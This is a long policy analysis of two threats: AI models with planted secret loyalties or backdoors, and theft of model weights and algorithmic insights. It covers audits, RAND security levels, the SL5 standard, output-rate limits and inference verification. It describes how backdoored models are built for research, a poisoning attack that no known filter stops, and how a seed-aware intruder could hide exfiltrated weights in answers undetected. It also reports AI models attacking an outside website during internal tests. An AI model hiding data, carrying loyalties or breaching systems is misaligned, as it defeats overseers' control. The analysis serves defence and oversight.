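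The requirement for independent audit tools would be the hardest to meet. Companies that sold fine-tuned versions of the project's model could not supply them, because those versions would all be built from the same weights. Auditors could use open-source models or models from allied countries, but these would probably be weaker. Another option is to store copies of several companies' best models, along with their hashes, before any merger. A loyalty planted after the merger could not be in them. The copies would become outdated, but they would give auditors a few tools that the project's leader had never been able to tamper with.

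### Does the process pass the test?

Much of the process works the same way with one project or several. Write-once storage, records of where data came from, code review, separate teams for separate stages and hash checks make tampering harder for foreign spies and junior staff, however many other projects exist. Research on filters and audits is also useful in both cases.

Safeguards that depend on independence are harder to carry over to a single project. With several projects, independent directors can restrain a company's executives, and rival companies can supply audit tools. A merger could eliminate the directors' positions and bring the rivals into the same organisation. It would therefore be safer to give auditors their powers by law than by company policy, and for the law to cover any organisation that trains leading-edge AI, including a government one.

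Without outside overseers, the process could do more harm than good under one project. A leader who controls the approvals, the logs and the auditors could plant a secret loyalty and produce records showing that the model passed every check. Generals who would have been wary of an unchecked model might then trust this one with weapons. The process helps under both arrangements only if outsiders can verify it, which is harder with one project than with several because fewer outsiders have the necessary skill.

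Preventing secret loyalties probably has little effect on how many projects there are. Prevention costs money and slows research, which is hardest on the smallest companies, and very strict rules could drive some of them out. Introducing the requirements in stages, as Banerjee and Aarne propose for their standards, would reduce this effect. On the other hand, if several companies can show that nobody has tampered with their models, the government has one less reason to merge the companies.

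### Could the research teach attackers?

To test defences against secret loyalties, researchers have to build models that have them. When the research agenda appeared online, a commenter objected that this seemed "a very dual use technology", which attackers could use as well as defenders. A co-author agreed, but thought researchers could proceed responsibly, for instance by publishing what they learned from studying the models without explaining how they made them. He wanted the defences to be mature before real attacks began, and knew of no better way to achieve this than staging artificial attacks.

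Published work does not always follow that advice. Lamerton and Roger withheld the politician's name but described the training in detail, including the kinds and number of examples. Their method produces only a narrow loyalty in fairly small models, so these details probably help attackers little. Phantom Transfer is more troubling because it made public an attack that no known filter stops. However, an attack that nobody knows about is worse for defenders than one they can study, and other researchers might have discovered this one anyway.

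Who benefits from publication also matters. An executive who commands thousands of AI researchers hardly needs published papers, but outside auditors rely on them. Terrorists and weaker states would gain more than the executive from detailed instructions for creating a secret loyalty. This suggests publishing the research results, sharing the methods with auditors, and keeping the instructions for the most dangerous loyalties private. Banerjee and Aarne likewise want the government to classify the results of its staged attacks and share only general lessons with the companies.

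Davidson suggests that companies restrict information about their audits if attackers could otherwise use it to practise against them. If the likely attacker is the head of the company, keeping that information inside the company won't stop him, so outside auditors should keep some tests secret from the company. This is most important with a single project, because no rival will run tests that its leader hasn't seen.

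### A loyalty that nobody hides

The process checks that a model matches what the people in charge approved, so it does not protect against an open loyalty. If the approved model put a president's orders above the law, the process would even help him by preventing a dissenting engineer from secretly changing the model.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes how governments could come to adopt such models. In one example, a popular president announces that AI systems will replace officials throughout the government and must put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether his orders are legal. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but he goes ahead. In another, an army rushes to buy robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone settling which takes priority when the two conflict.

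Forethought recommends rules that AI systems must follow the law, that government AI must not serve a party's interests, and that nobody may control enough military AI to stage a coup. The rules also have to forbid some things that are currently legal, since planting a secret loyalty may not be a crime. Such rules are easier to enforce with several projects, because a company can write them into its contracts with the government, which the government can't change on its own. A government-owned project has no such contract.

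Rules against open loyalty and checks on the training process support each other. The rules give a would-be dictator a reason to hide the loyalty, so the checks are needed to detect it. If the checks work, he has to ask for the loyalty openly, while judges, legislators and soldiers can still refuse. Checking the training data will not restore their power to refuse if they have already lost it.

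## Information security: what must be protected and what research could add

Hadshar and Davidson's other proposal is research and development to improve information security. Hashes and approvals make it harder to change a model secretly, but they do little against theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies. It concentrates on the weights because they contain the result of everything a developer has spent. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and some knowledge of the network's layout (its architecture), which the weights may reveal. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or make it refuse dangerous requests.

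Weights are also easier to guard than most of what a project owns. They can fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them. Most people who work with a model only need to send it prompts, so a company can keep the weights on a few machines and let staff use the model through software that prevents them from copying the weights. Even so, by RAND's count, at least one leading model and perhaps two had leaked by 2024, and a leak cannot be undone.

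### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale ranks a system by the most powerful attackers it can probably stop.

| Level | What the system can probably stop | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and the company's own employees | Ten people, several months (employees have fewer resources but more access) | $1 million |
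| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL1, a company uses multifactor authentication and well-known commercial security products. At SL2, it keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, and it brings in outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. At SL3, it has to assume that the attacker may be an employee or have taken over an employee's computer. It therefore gives very few people access to the weights, requires several people to authorise sensitive operations, and builds two independent layers of defence. SL4 adds isolated storage, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave and, where available, chips that protect the weights while the model is running.

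The gaps between levels are large. A company at SL3 should be able to stop ten professional criminals with $1 million, but the most capable states can carry out operations one size larger more than 100 times a year. RAND says systems at the lower levels can "likely" stop the attacks they are meant to stop, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. The listed measures are estimated minimums, so a company could adopt them all and still be vulnerable.

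### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

Two years later, the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind the models. The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain these insights, from exploiting badly configured systems and compromising suppliers to bribery and break-ins. Most also threaten model weights. Six are specific to insights, including former employees taking knowledge with them, outsiders drawing it out of staff in conversation, and people seeing a researcher's screen.

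A project has to defend against all 44 attack vectors. If each vector on its own gave an attacker an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tried them all would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁴⁴). Real attacks usually combine several vectors, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows why RAND defines each security level as a bundle of measures.

Some of the most valuable insights take only a few sentences to explain. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Many employees need these insights to do their jobs, so copies end up in code, documents, slides and messages. Outsiders can sometimes work them out from how a product behaves. The experts rated human intelligence, meaning spies and careless talk,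 as the most serious threat, and technical controls alone can't prevent it.

Stolen model weights are useful immediately, but newer models will overtake them. A stolen algorithmic insight is of little use without chips, data and engineers, but a rival that has these can use it in every model it builds from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much computing power as the leader to match its results. Stealing the leader's insights could remove most of that disadvantage.

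### How the highest levels change an organisation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels for protecting insights, ISL1 to ISL5, which build on the levels for weights. The first two are good practice and hardly disrupt work. Staff begin to notice the difference at ISL3, where the company labels documents by sensitivity, bans personal devices for AI research, monitors employees for unusual behaviour, and divides research into compartments so that people learn only what their work requires.

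At ISL4, employees have to report certain relationships, submit publications for review and follow strict rules on foreign travel. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and the company screens them when they leave secure rooms, which need soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. At ISL5, nobody may work remotely on protected insights. The company restricts travel further, provides living quarters on site and forbids anyone to belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

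That last rule is especially awkward for AI research, which often advances by combining ideas from different areas. The experts generally agreed that the top levels would be costly and necessary to stop the strongest attackers, but disagreed about whether they were worth the cost. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms essential, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money.

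As a compromise, a company could aim to protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2. This would protect its current model much better than the knowledge needed to build the next one.

Automation might make the restrictions easier to bear, because fewer people have to know the insights if AI systems do most of the research on a closed network. But those systems could then leak the insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might reveal one team's secrets to another, and at ISL4 they would ban assistants that run on outside machines.

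### A standard for the highest level

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that also draws on security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. They want leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

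The draft is mainly for a company that has almost automated its own AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept cutting the model off from the internet. Thiergart and colleagues therefore design a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", which are groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave is in a single facility and runs only tested and digitally signed code, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Researchers and AI agents run their experiments in the wider network, where they can try new code more freely.

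The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio leaks, and entrances with two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an employee in. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

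The draft starts with buildings, staff vetting and hardware because they take the longest. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't build a shielded data centre quickly. Chipmakers need years to develop security features, and a customer who asks for one after the design is finished has to wait for a later generation of chips. Starting early gives a company the option of adopting SL5 without committing it to the daily restrictions.

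Even so, companies may reach SL5 too late, because the leading ones expect AI to be able to develop its successors unaided by 2028. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before reaching SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues also leave some technical and legal questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states. The closed network can't serve the public, so a company that sells access to its best model would need other defences for the servers that answer customers.

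### How secure the companies are now

The leading companies appear to be at least two levels short of SL5. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3.

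All three accounts rest on the same newspaper report and its unnamed sources, so they don't confirm one another. The difference matters because a company below SL3 can't reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee. On either account, neither company can reliably stop a foreign intelligence service.

An incident in April 2026 showed how access to a model can spread beyond the people a company has chosen. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to about 40 companies so that they could improve their security before a wider release. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly kept using the model,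 but not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident affected its core systems or anything beyond the contractor's environment.

The group could use the model, but nobody reported that it had copied the weights. It would lose the model once Anthropic closed off its access, whereas a thief with the weights could keep the model for good. The incident therefore shows that a company's security depends on its contractors and customers, but not that Anthropic's weights were easy to steal. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a chat group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, but thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and an intelligence service would have needed help from only one of them.

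Anthropic had also left details about Mythos in a publicly accessible database before it announced the model. An attacker doesn't need to be sophisticated to exploit this kind of mistake. The experts in RAND's 2026 study judged that even amateurs could make use of misconfigured systems, exposed passwords and former employees. A company that neglects these basics would still be easy to steal from, even if it spent heavily on shielded rooms.

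AI systems can also breach security from the inside. In July, OpenAI models in internal tests attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). A system that can reach another company's computers from a test environment might also be able to carry secrets out of it. According to Mills (2026, *Scoop*), by September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Incidents can range from minor rule violations to serious attacks, so the count doesn't measure how safe the weights are, but it does show how much security teams have to examine.

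### Limiting how much data can leave

The sheer size of the weights gives defenders an advantage. If the weights take up W gigabytes and at most B gigabytes can leave the company's servers each day, then stealing a full copy over the network takes at least

T = W ÷ B days.

For 1,000 GB of weights and 100 GB of output a day, T is 10 days. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, which is why Thiergart and colleagues use it as a last line of defence. A separate hardware device has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off one set in software.

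Ten days gives a security team some time to react, but an undetected intruder could wait. To stretch the theft to two years, the company would have to limit outgoing data to about 1.4 GB a day. A service that sends its customers 100 GB a day can't do that. An enclave used only for internal research has a better chance of staying under the limit, because its operators can keep data-intensive programs inside, remove the model's written reasoning from its answers, and send out summaries instead of full results.

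In this calculation, B has to be the combined limit on every exit. If a company ran ten copies of the model, each behind its own limit of 100 GB a day, an intruder who controlled all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in one day. W should be the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. Developers often store weights at lower precision, which saves space but somewhat reduces quality. If a copy a quarter of the size were good enough for the thief, the theft would take 2.5 days instead of 10.

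A limit on output can't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building, so the company also needs guards and locks. It also can't stop customers from training an imitation of the model on its legitimate answers. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the outputs the company needs from it, and they say other controls are necessary where this is not true. A model that runs thousands of experiments a day might produce too much data for a strict limit.

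The draft standard may burden training the most. Companies sometimes spread a training run over several sites, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the standard, any transfer above the limit has to be carried on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one such delivery a day, but they call the idea speculative. Otherwise, a company would have to do the whole run in one facility.

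### Checking that answers are genuine

A company that serves the public can't severely limit its model's output, but it can make most of that output useless for stealing the weights. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an intruder who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Their approach relies on a model's answers being almost entirely predictable to someone who has the right information.

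A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one with the help of random numbers. These numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence when it starts from the same number, called the seed. Anyone with the prompt, the seed and a trusted copy of the model can therefore work out which tokens the model should have chosen. The check has five steps:

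1. A gateway between the server and the internet records each prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can secretly alter.
2. A separate, isolated server selects some of the answers at random, so the intruder can't predict which ones it will check.
3. This server runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and answer, and works out which token should have come next at every position.
4. It scores each token in the answer by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it with that seed.
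5. Security staff investigate suspicious answers. The company can also hold answers back until they pass the check.

Honest servers don't always reproduce the same text, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions, so an intruder who wants to pass the check can hide information only at those positions.

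In an idealised example with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a free choice among all tokens carries 17 bits, a choice between two carries one bit, and a forced choice carries none. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, the average is 0.02 bits per token, about 0.1% of what a free choice carries.

Rinberg and colleagues' measured limit is less tight but still strong. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, they reduced the share of the channel that an intruder could use to under 0.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The theft would therefore take more than 200 times as long. If f is the usable share, the minimum time becomes

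T = W ÷ (B × f).

For one terabyte of weights, 100 GB of output a day and f = 0.005, the time is 1,000 ÷ (100 × 0.005) = 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The table shows how the result changes with more traffic or a smaller copy.

| Size of the copy | Output per day | Minimum time, no check | Minimum time, 0.5% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 10 days | 2,000 days |
| 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 200 days |
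| 250 GB | 100 GB | 2.5 days | 500 days |
| 250 GB | 1,000 GB | 6 hours | 50 days |

The second row matches Rinberg and colleagues' example. After 200 days, newer models might have overtaken the stolen one, though it could still be dangerous. In the last row, the check delays the thief by less than two months, so a popular service would also need to catch the thief.

The times without a check are shorter than a real intruder could manage, because they assume that the intruder replaces every answer with pieces of the weights. Customers would then receive gibberish and complain within minutes. An intruder who kept the answers readable would be much slower even without the check, so the check would slow a careful intruder by less than a factor of 200.

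The check should take fairly little compute. Writing an answer takes one step per token, whereas the trusted copy can process a finished answer all at once, which uses the chips three to five times more efficiently. The company can also check just a sample of messages. If an average message is 2 KB, 100 GB a day is 50 million messages. If 1% of them contain hidden data, a random sample of 0.2%, or 100,000 messages, will include about 1,000 that do.

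The main drawback is that the method needs a second secure system. The checking server needs its own copy of the model, so it is another target, and the method fails if the intruder controls it too. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the intruder can't get data out any other way. They tested models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and did not test a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

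They also left each company to decide when a suspicious token should set off an alarm, which turns out to be difficult. If 0.01% of honest tokens look dangerous, 250 honest answers of 500 tokens each will contain about a dozen dangerous-looking tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which is to sound the alarm at the first such token. In simulations of 250 answers each, the alarm went off in at least 98% of honest runs. It never went off in runs where an intruder leaked data without knowing the seed.

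Their own method adds up weaker evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, provided the prompts, model and equipment stay similar to those used to set it up. It caught intruders who didn't know the seed in every run on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed could do better by hiding data only where rounding errors were likely. On one of the models, the method caught none of these leaks within 250 answers at any of the rates tested, so keeping the seed secret is a useful defence in itself.

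These misses don't contradict the 0.5% limit, which restricts how fast an undetected intruder can leak data but doesn't guarantee detection. A leak slow enough to escape detection would take a very long time to move a terabyte, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that it would be fast enough for small secrets. At 100 GB a day, 0.5% is 500 MB, so a written description of an algorithmic insight could get out in seconds if the intruder had a copy on the server. Limits and checks of this kind protect weights because weights are large, but they do almost nothing to protect insights.

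### Chips that protect the weights while running

A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. On an ordinary server, an intruder who controls the main processor may be able to read them at that point. Confidential computing is a way to prevent this. Only the AI chip can decrypt the weights, and it encrypts its results before the rest of the server can see them. The chip uses a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The company sends the weights only after receiving this proof.

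Some commercial chips already do part of this. Thiergart and colleagues also point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls access to its own memory and does not rely on the main processor being secure. They want future chips to encrypt the data they send one another, detect physical tampering, and perhaps erase their contents in response.

Current products fall short of that. Memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a secure area of the main processor, and chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Today's chips also can't prevent an intruder from combining individually permitted operations to leak data. Tampering with a chip at the factory could bypass all the other protections.

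Chipmakers have to design these features years before anyone can buy them. A company could avoid some of the wait by allowing its chips to run only a small set of programs that it has checked for leaks, both individually and in combination, but this would make its software more complicated to develop. Whichever chips they choose, buyers also need to inspect critical parts and keep track of suppliers.

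### AI that finds and fixes software flaws

Anthropic used the AI model Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. AI can therefore find many flaws in software that skilled people have examined for years. It is unclear whether this helps defenders more than attackers, who can use the same tools.

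Defenders can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and one fix protects everybody who installs it. A leading AI project also controls its own servers, can update them quickly and may have a better model than its attackers. Attackers, however, need only one unfixed flaw. Lindner points out that AI can work without rest and makes attacks possible for people who previously lacked the skill. He thinks defenders now have much less time to react, and that those who refuse to use AI have no chance of keeping up.

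The number of fixed flaws is a poor measure of safety because it doesn't show how many remain. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. If defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each flaw, independently of the others, there is an 88% chance that at least one remains (1 − 0.9²⁰). If they have a 99% chance of fixing each, this drops to 18%. A clean-up may therefore achieve little against a determined state unless it is very thorough, in which case it could achieve a lot.

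It also matters whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If similar models tend to find similar flaws, defenders who search first can fix most of what attackers would later discover. Anthropic tried to give defenders this head start by restricting Mythos Preview, but the chat group's access on the first day shows how hard a head start is to preserve. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed its next leading model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Such delays give defenders more time but reduce the developer's sales.

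These tools probably favour defence for a rich AI project that installs fixes quickly. They probably help its smaller suppliers less, and an attacker can reach the project through a supplier. Lindner expects smaller companies in general to struggle most against AI attacks. The evidence so far consists mainly of flaws found and fixed, but how often attacks succeed matters more.

Researchers could use formal verification to rule out a whole class of flaws, including those that no search has found. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. RAND's 2026 report calls for formally verified system software at ISL5. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts a great deal of work, and AI could greatly reduce that work. However, a proof covers only the properties written into the specification, and it can't stop an authorised employee from misusing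 their access.

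## Whether better security helps under both structures

Better and cheaper security should help a single AGI project withstand heavier attacks, and help several projects afford protection that only a state could otherwise buy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that keeping out most foreign intelligence services costs a project $4 billion a year, and that each of four companies will spend at most $1 billion a year on security. None could afford that protection alone, but all four could if they merged. If research cuts the price to $1 billion, each company can buy it without merging. A merged project would then have $3 billion a year left to spend on defences against stronger attackers.

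### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose each project has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen, and better security cuts this to 2%. With four independent projects, the chance of at least one theft falls from 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) to 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). In percentage points, that drop is more than three times as large as the drop for a single project.

These figures assume that attackers would treat a single project like any one of the four companies, and that a failure at one company doesn't make a failure at another more likely. The table shows what happens if either assumption is wrong, or if one company doesn't improve its security.

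| Situation | Chance of at least one theft, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One project, one attempt | 10% | 2% |
| One project, four attempts | 34% | 8% |
| Four projects, independent failures | 34% | 8% |
| Four projects, fully shared failures | 10% | 2% |
| Four projects, one of which never improves | 34% | 15% |

A merged project is no safer than four separate companies if the thieves who would have attacked each company all attack the project instead. Having the four companies rely on the same software makes a theft less likely, but it lets anyone who can rob one rob them all. A shared failure is the worst case for secret loyalties because it leaves no clean model to check the others. It matters less for theft, since someone who already has one leading model gains little from three similar ones.

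A single project could also provoke a much stronger attacker than any company would face. If that attacker has a 50% chance of success with or without the security improvements, the research doesn't help against them, but it still keeps out weaker thieves.

### Are several projects only as safe as the weakest?

A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's note did not believe that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, because "the overall security ends up being that of the weakest link". The commenter added that more projects mean more people who can talk carelessly or spy.

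Another commenter illustrated the problem with invented numbers. In the example, a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project. If there are three companies, the thief has to divide the effort and has only a 33% chance against each, but the chance of robbing at least one rises to 70%. Each company's risk would have to be about 21% for the three together to be as safe as the single project. The commenter assumed that the three companies have similar models, and admitted that this is probably wrong. But people who favour several projects because the projects balance one another's power rely on the same assumption.

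Hadshar agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, but said the important question is whether several projects can be secure enough. She expected that the US government could provide SL4 protection, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. This gets harder with more projects, because keeping the total chance of a theft at 10% allows a risk of about 5% each for two projects but only about 2% each for five. She also doubted that a merger would reduce the number of people who could leak. Three companies with 100 employees each might become one project with 1,000 if the government put enough money into beating China.

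Nobody has shown that Hadshar is right about the government. The leading companies were apparently no higher than SL3 in December 2026, so there is no example of even one AI company with the protection she describes. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in a talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*) that SL5 will require industry and government to work together, but that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and many of its technical staff are not US citizens. A merger would solve neither problem, because the single project would need many of the same people.

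A third commenter objected to how Hadshar and Davidson compared the two structures, arguing that a model with given abilities is equally worth stealing whoever built it, so a better-protected single project should be less likely to lose it. Davidson replied that if the US put all its resources into one project, that decision would convince China to try much harder to steal the weights. The commenter found this plausible.

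These disputes matter for deciding whether to merge the companies, but they are not arguments against security research. If several projects are only as safe as the weakest, improving the weakest one is extremely valuable, but the research may not reach it. In the table's last row, three companies adopt the improvements and one doesn't, so the risk falls only to 15%. If thieves attack only the least secure company, the improvements at the other three achieve nothing. Free tools and compulsory minimum standards would therefore do more good than extra protection at the most careful company.

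### Secure weights and the race

A bigger worry is that secure weights make racing more attractive. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and hardly anybody would pay for it. If nobody could steal models, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else. Each step towards better security might therefore encourage more investment and more racing. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* adds that secure weights make losing worse, because the loser can't catch up by stealing the winner's model. That post presents this as a plausible effect, not as a reason to think security does more harm than good.

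Jordan points out a problem with his own argument. It implies that nobody should invest much in AGI while states can steal the results, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Fear of theft evidently does little to discourage investors, so reducing it may not encourage them much. He also says he left out the risk that criminals or terrorists misuse stolen models, which makes the case for security much stronger.

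Security also affects how long the United States can expect to stay ahead of China. Let L be the American lead in months if nobody steals anything, and t the chance of a theft that wipes the lead out. The expected lead is

(1 − t) × L.

If L is 12 and the chances of theft are those in the first and third rows of the table, better security lengthens the expected lead from 10.8 to 11.8 months with one project, and from 7.9 to 11.1 months with four. The United States could use the extra time to slow down and work on safety, or to gain an advantage that no other country could challenge.

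Hadshar and Davidson think that making weights harder to steal would probably reduce racing, because the United States would feel more secure, but they call this a complicated empirical question. They also note that racing depends on the perceived lead. A government that suspects China has already copied its best model will keep racing, even if no theft took place. Security therefore reduces racing more if officials have good reason to trust it, which is an argument for tamper-proof logs and independent testing as well as stronger protections against theft.

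### Security for a would-be autocrat

One objection is that a single project's leader who wanted to seize power could use excellent security to keep out legislators and journalists as well as foreign spies. Jordan describes a similar possibility in a fully secure world, where the winner can dominate everyone.

The best reply is that theft gives power to whoever is good at stealing, not to the citizens an autocrat would threaten. *Lock Down the Labs*, from the influential 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, warns that a country that can't protect its model weights is building AGI for the Chinese Communist Party, and perhaps for North Korea. Terrorists could also steal a model and get around its safety measures. A foreign dictatorship with a stolen copy might limit what an American autocrat could do abroad, but it would have no reason to restore elections in the United States.

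Still, better security doesn't have to strengthen the person in charge, as long as some of the approvals it requires come from people he can't dismiss. Forethought's plan for an international project applies this principle by giving each founding member part of the encrypted weights. The same technology would make a leader more powerful if he held all the keys, so under a single project, who controls access matters as much as how strong the security is.

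### The cost to safety research

Very strict security slows down AI safety research. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the fullest account of this problem. Scientists have few general theories of how to keep advanced AI under control, so most safety researchers learn by experimenting on the most capable model they can get. Strict security limits who can use that model and for what. Researchers have to wait for approval to run experiments, and they may be unable to export data about the model's internal activity because it could reveal too much about the weights. They also hear less about other teams' results and can't freely use the newest model as an assistant. The post suggests that these limits may slow safety research more than they slow work on making AI more capable.

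The author nevertheless considers it a minimal burden for anyone who develops technology that could cause extreme harm. But safety research also prevents extreme harm, and security can slow it. The expected lead gives a rough idea of how much delay is acceptable. With four projects, better security lengthens the expected lead from 7.9 to 11.1 months, so safety researchers get more done during the lead unless security slows their work by more than 29%. With one project, the lead grows only from 10.8 to 11.8 months, and the limit is 8%. If the single project faces four attempts at theft instead of one, its limit also rises to 29%. These estimates leave out the benefit of keeping AGI away from criminals, so the true limits are probably higher. But very burdensome security could do more harm than good, especially at a single project that was already fairly safe.

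Security research can reduce that burden. The draft SL5 standard, for example, confines its strictest controls to the enclaves that hold the most sensitive models. Being selective about what to protect would also help. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage answers people who think that stopping theft by states is impossible or would slow research too much. He thinks preventing theft is sometimes worth it, though he accepts that attackers need to succeed only once and notes that the Stuxnet cyberattack reportedly cost around a billion dollars. He considers model weights a good target for protection. If a project guards its weights strictly and its ideas less strictly, safety researchers can still talk to one another. Thiergart likewise warns that the extreme separation of teams common in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

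If several companies are building AGI, one that adopts strict security on its own may fall behind less careful rivals, so companies have a reason to resist strict security unless the same rules apply to all of them. A single project has no domestic rivals, but its leaders could still use competition with China as an excuse to relax the rules.

### What rivals can learn without stealing

Even perfect security would not keep AGI within one project for long, because rivals can train their own models on a leading model's public answers or discover the same methods independently. *Implications of the AI security gap* considers a scenario in which AGI arrives soon and no company has a crucial secret. The author expects that other Western groups, and perhaps Chinese ones, would then build AGI within a year of the first, even if nobody could steal from the leader. The author thinks only strong intervention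 by the US government during that year could keep AGI from spreading to terrorists.

The less time rivals need to catch up, the less there is to gain by preventing theft. If the American lead without theft is 3 months instead of 12, better security adds about 24 days to the expected lead with four projects and about a week with one.

But the same post argues that a company should try to reduce the number of actors that can steal its model, even if it can't stop the best state agencies, and calls such a reduction "robustly good". A state that steals AGI will probably guard it, since it doesn't want terrorists to have it either.

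Thiergart adds that security would still matter if China had caught up, because each side would then have more reason to sabotage the other. Once AI does most AI research, progress could become so fast that a country never recovers from a setback, though she says nobody knows how long the delay would have to be. Protecting integrity could therefore become more valuable as protecting confidentiality becomes less valuable. Integrity may also be harder to protect than confidentiality because, as *Implications of the AI security gap* points out, a closed network can strictly limit what leaves but still has to bring in large amounts of training data.

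### Letting auditors in

A company can also use security as an excuse to keep outsiders from discovering a dangerous model or a secret loyalty. But giving auditors access does create a security risk.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for auditors. At the lowest, auditors get black-box access and minimal information. At the middle level, they can also fine-tune the model, see some of its internal activity and get substantial information about how the company trained and tested it. At the highest, they get white-box access and comprehensive information about the model's training data and safeguards. Each step up makes an audit more reliable but gives a dishonest or careless auditor more to leak. At the middle level, an auditor may be able to work out details of the network's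 design, and at the highest, they might reconstruct some of the weights. Auditors who work for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

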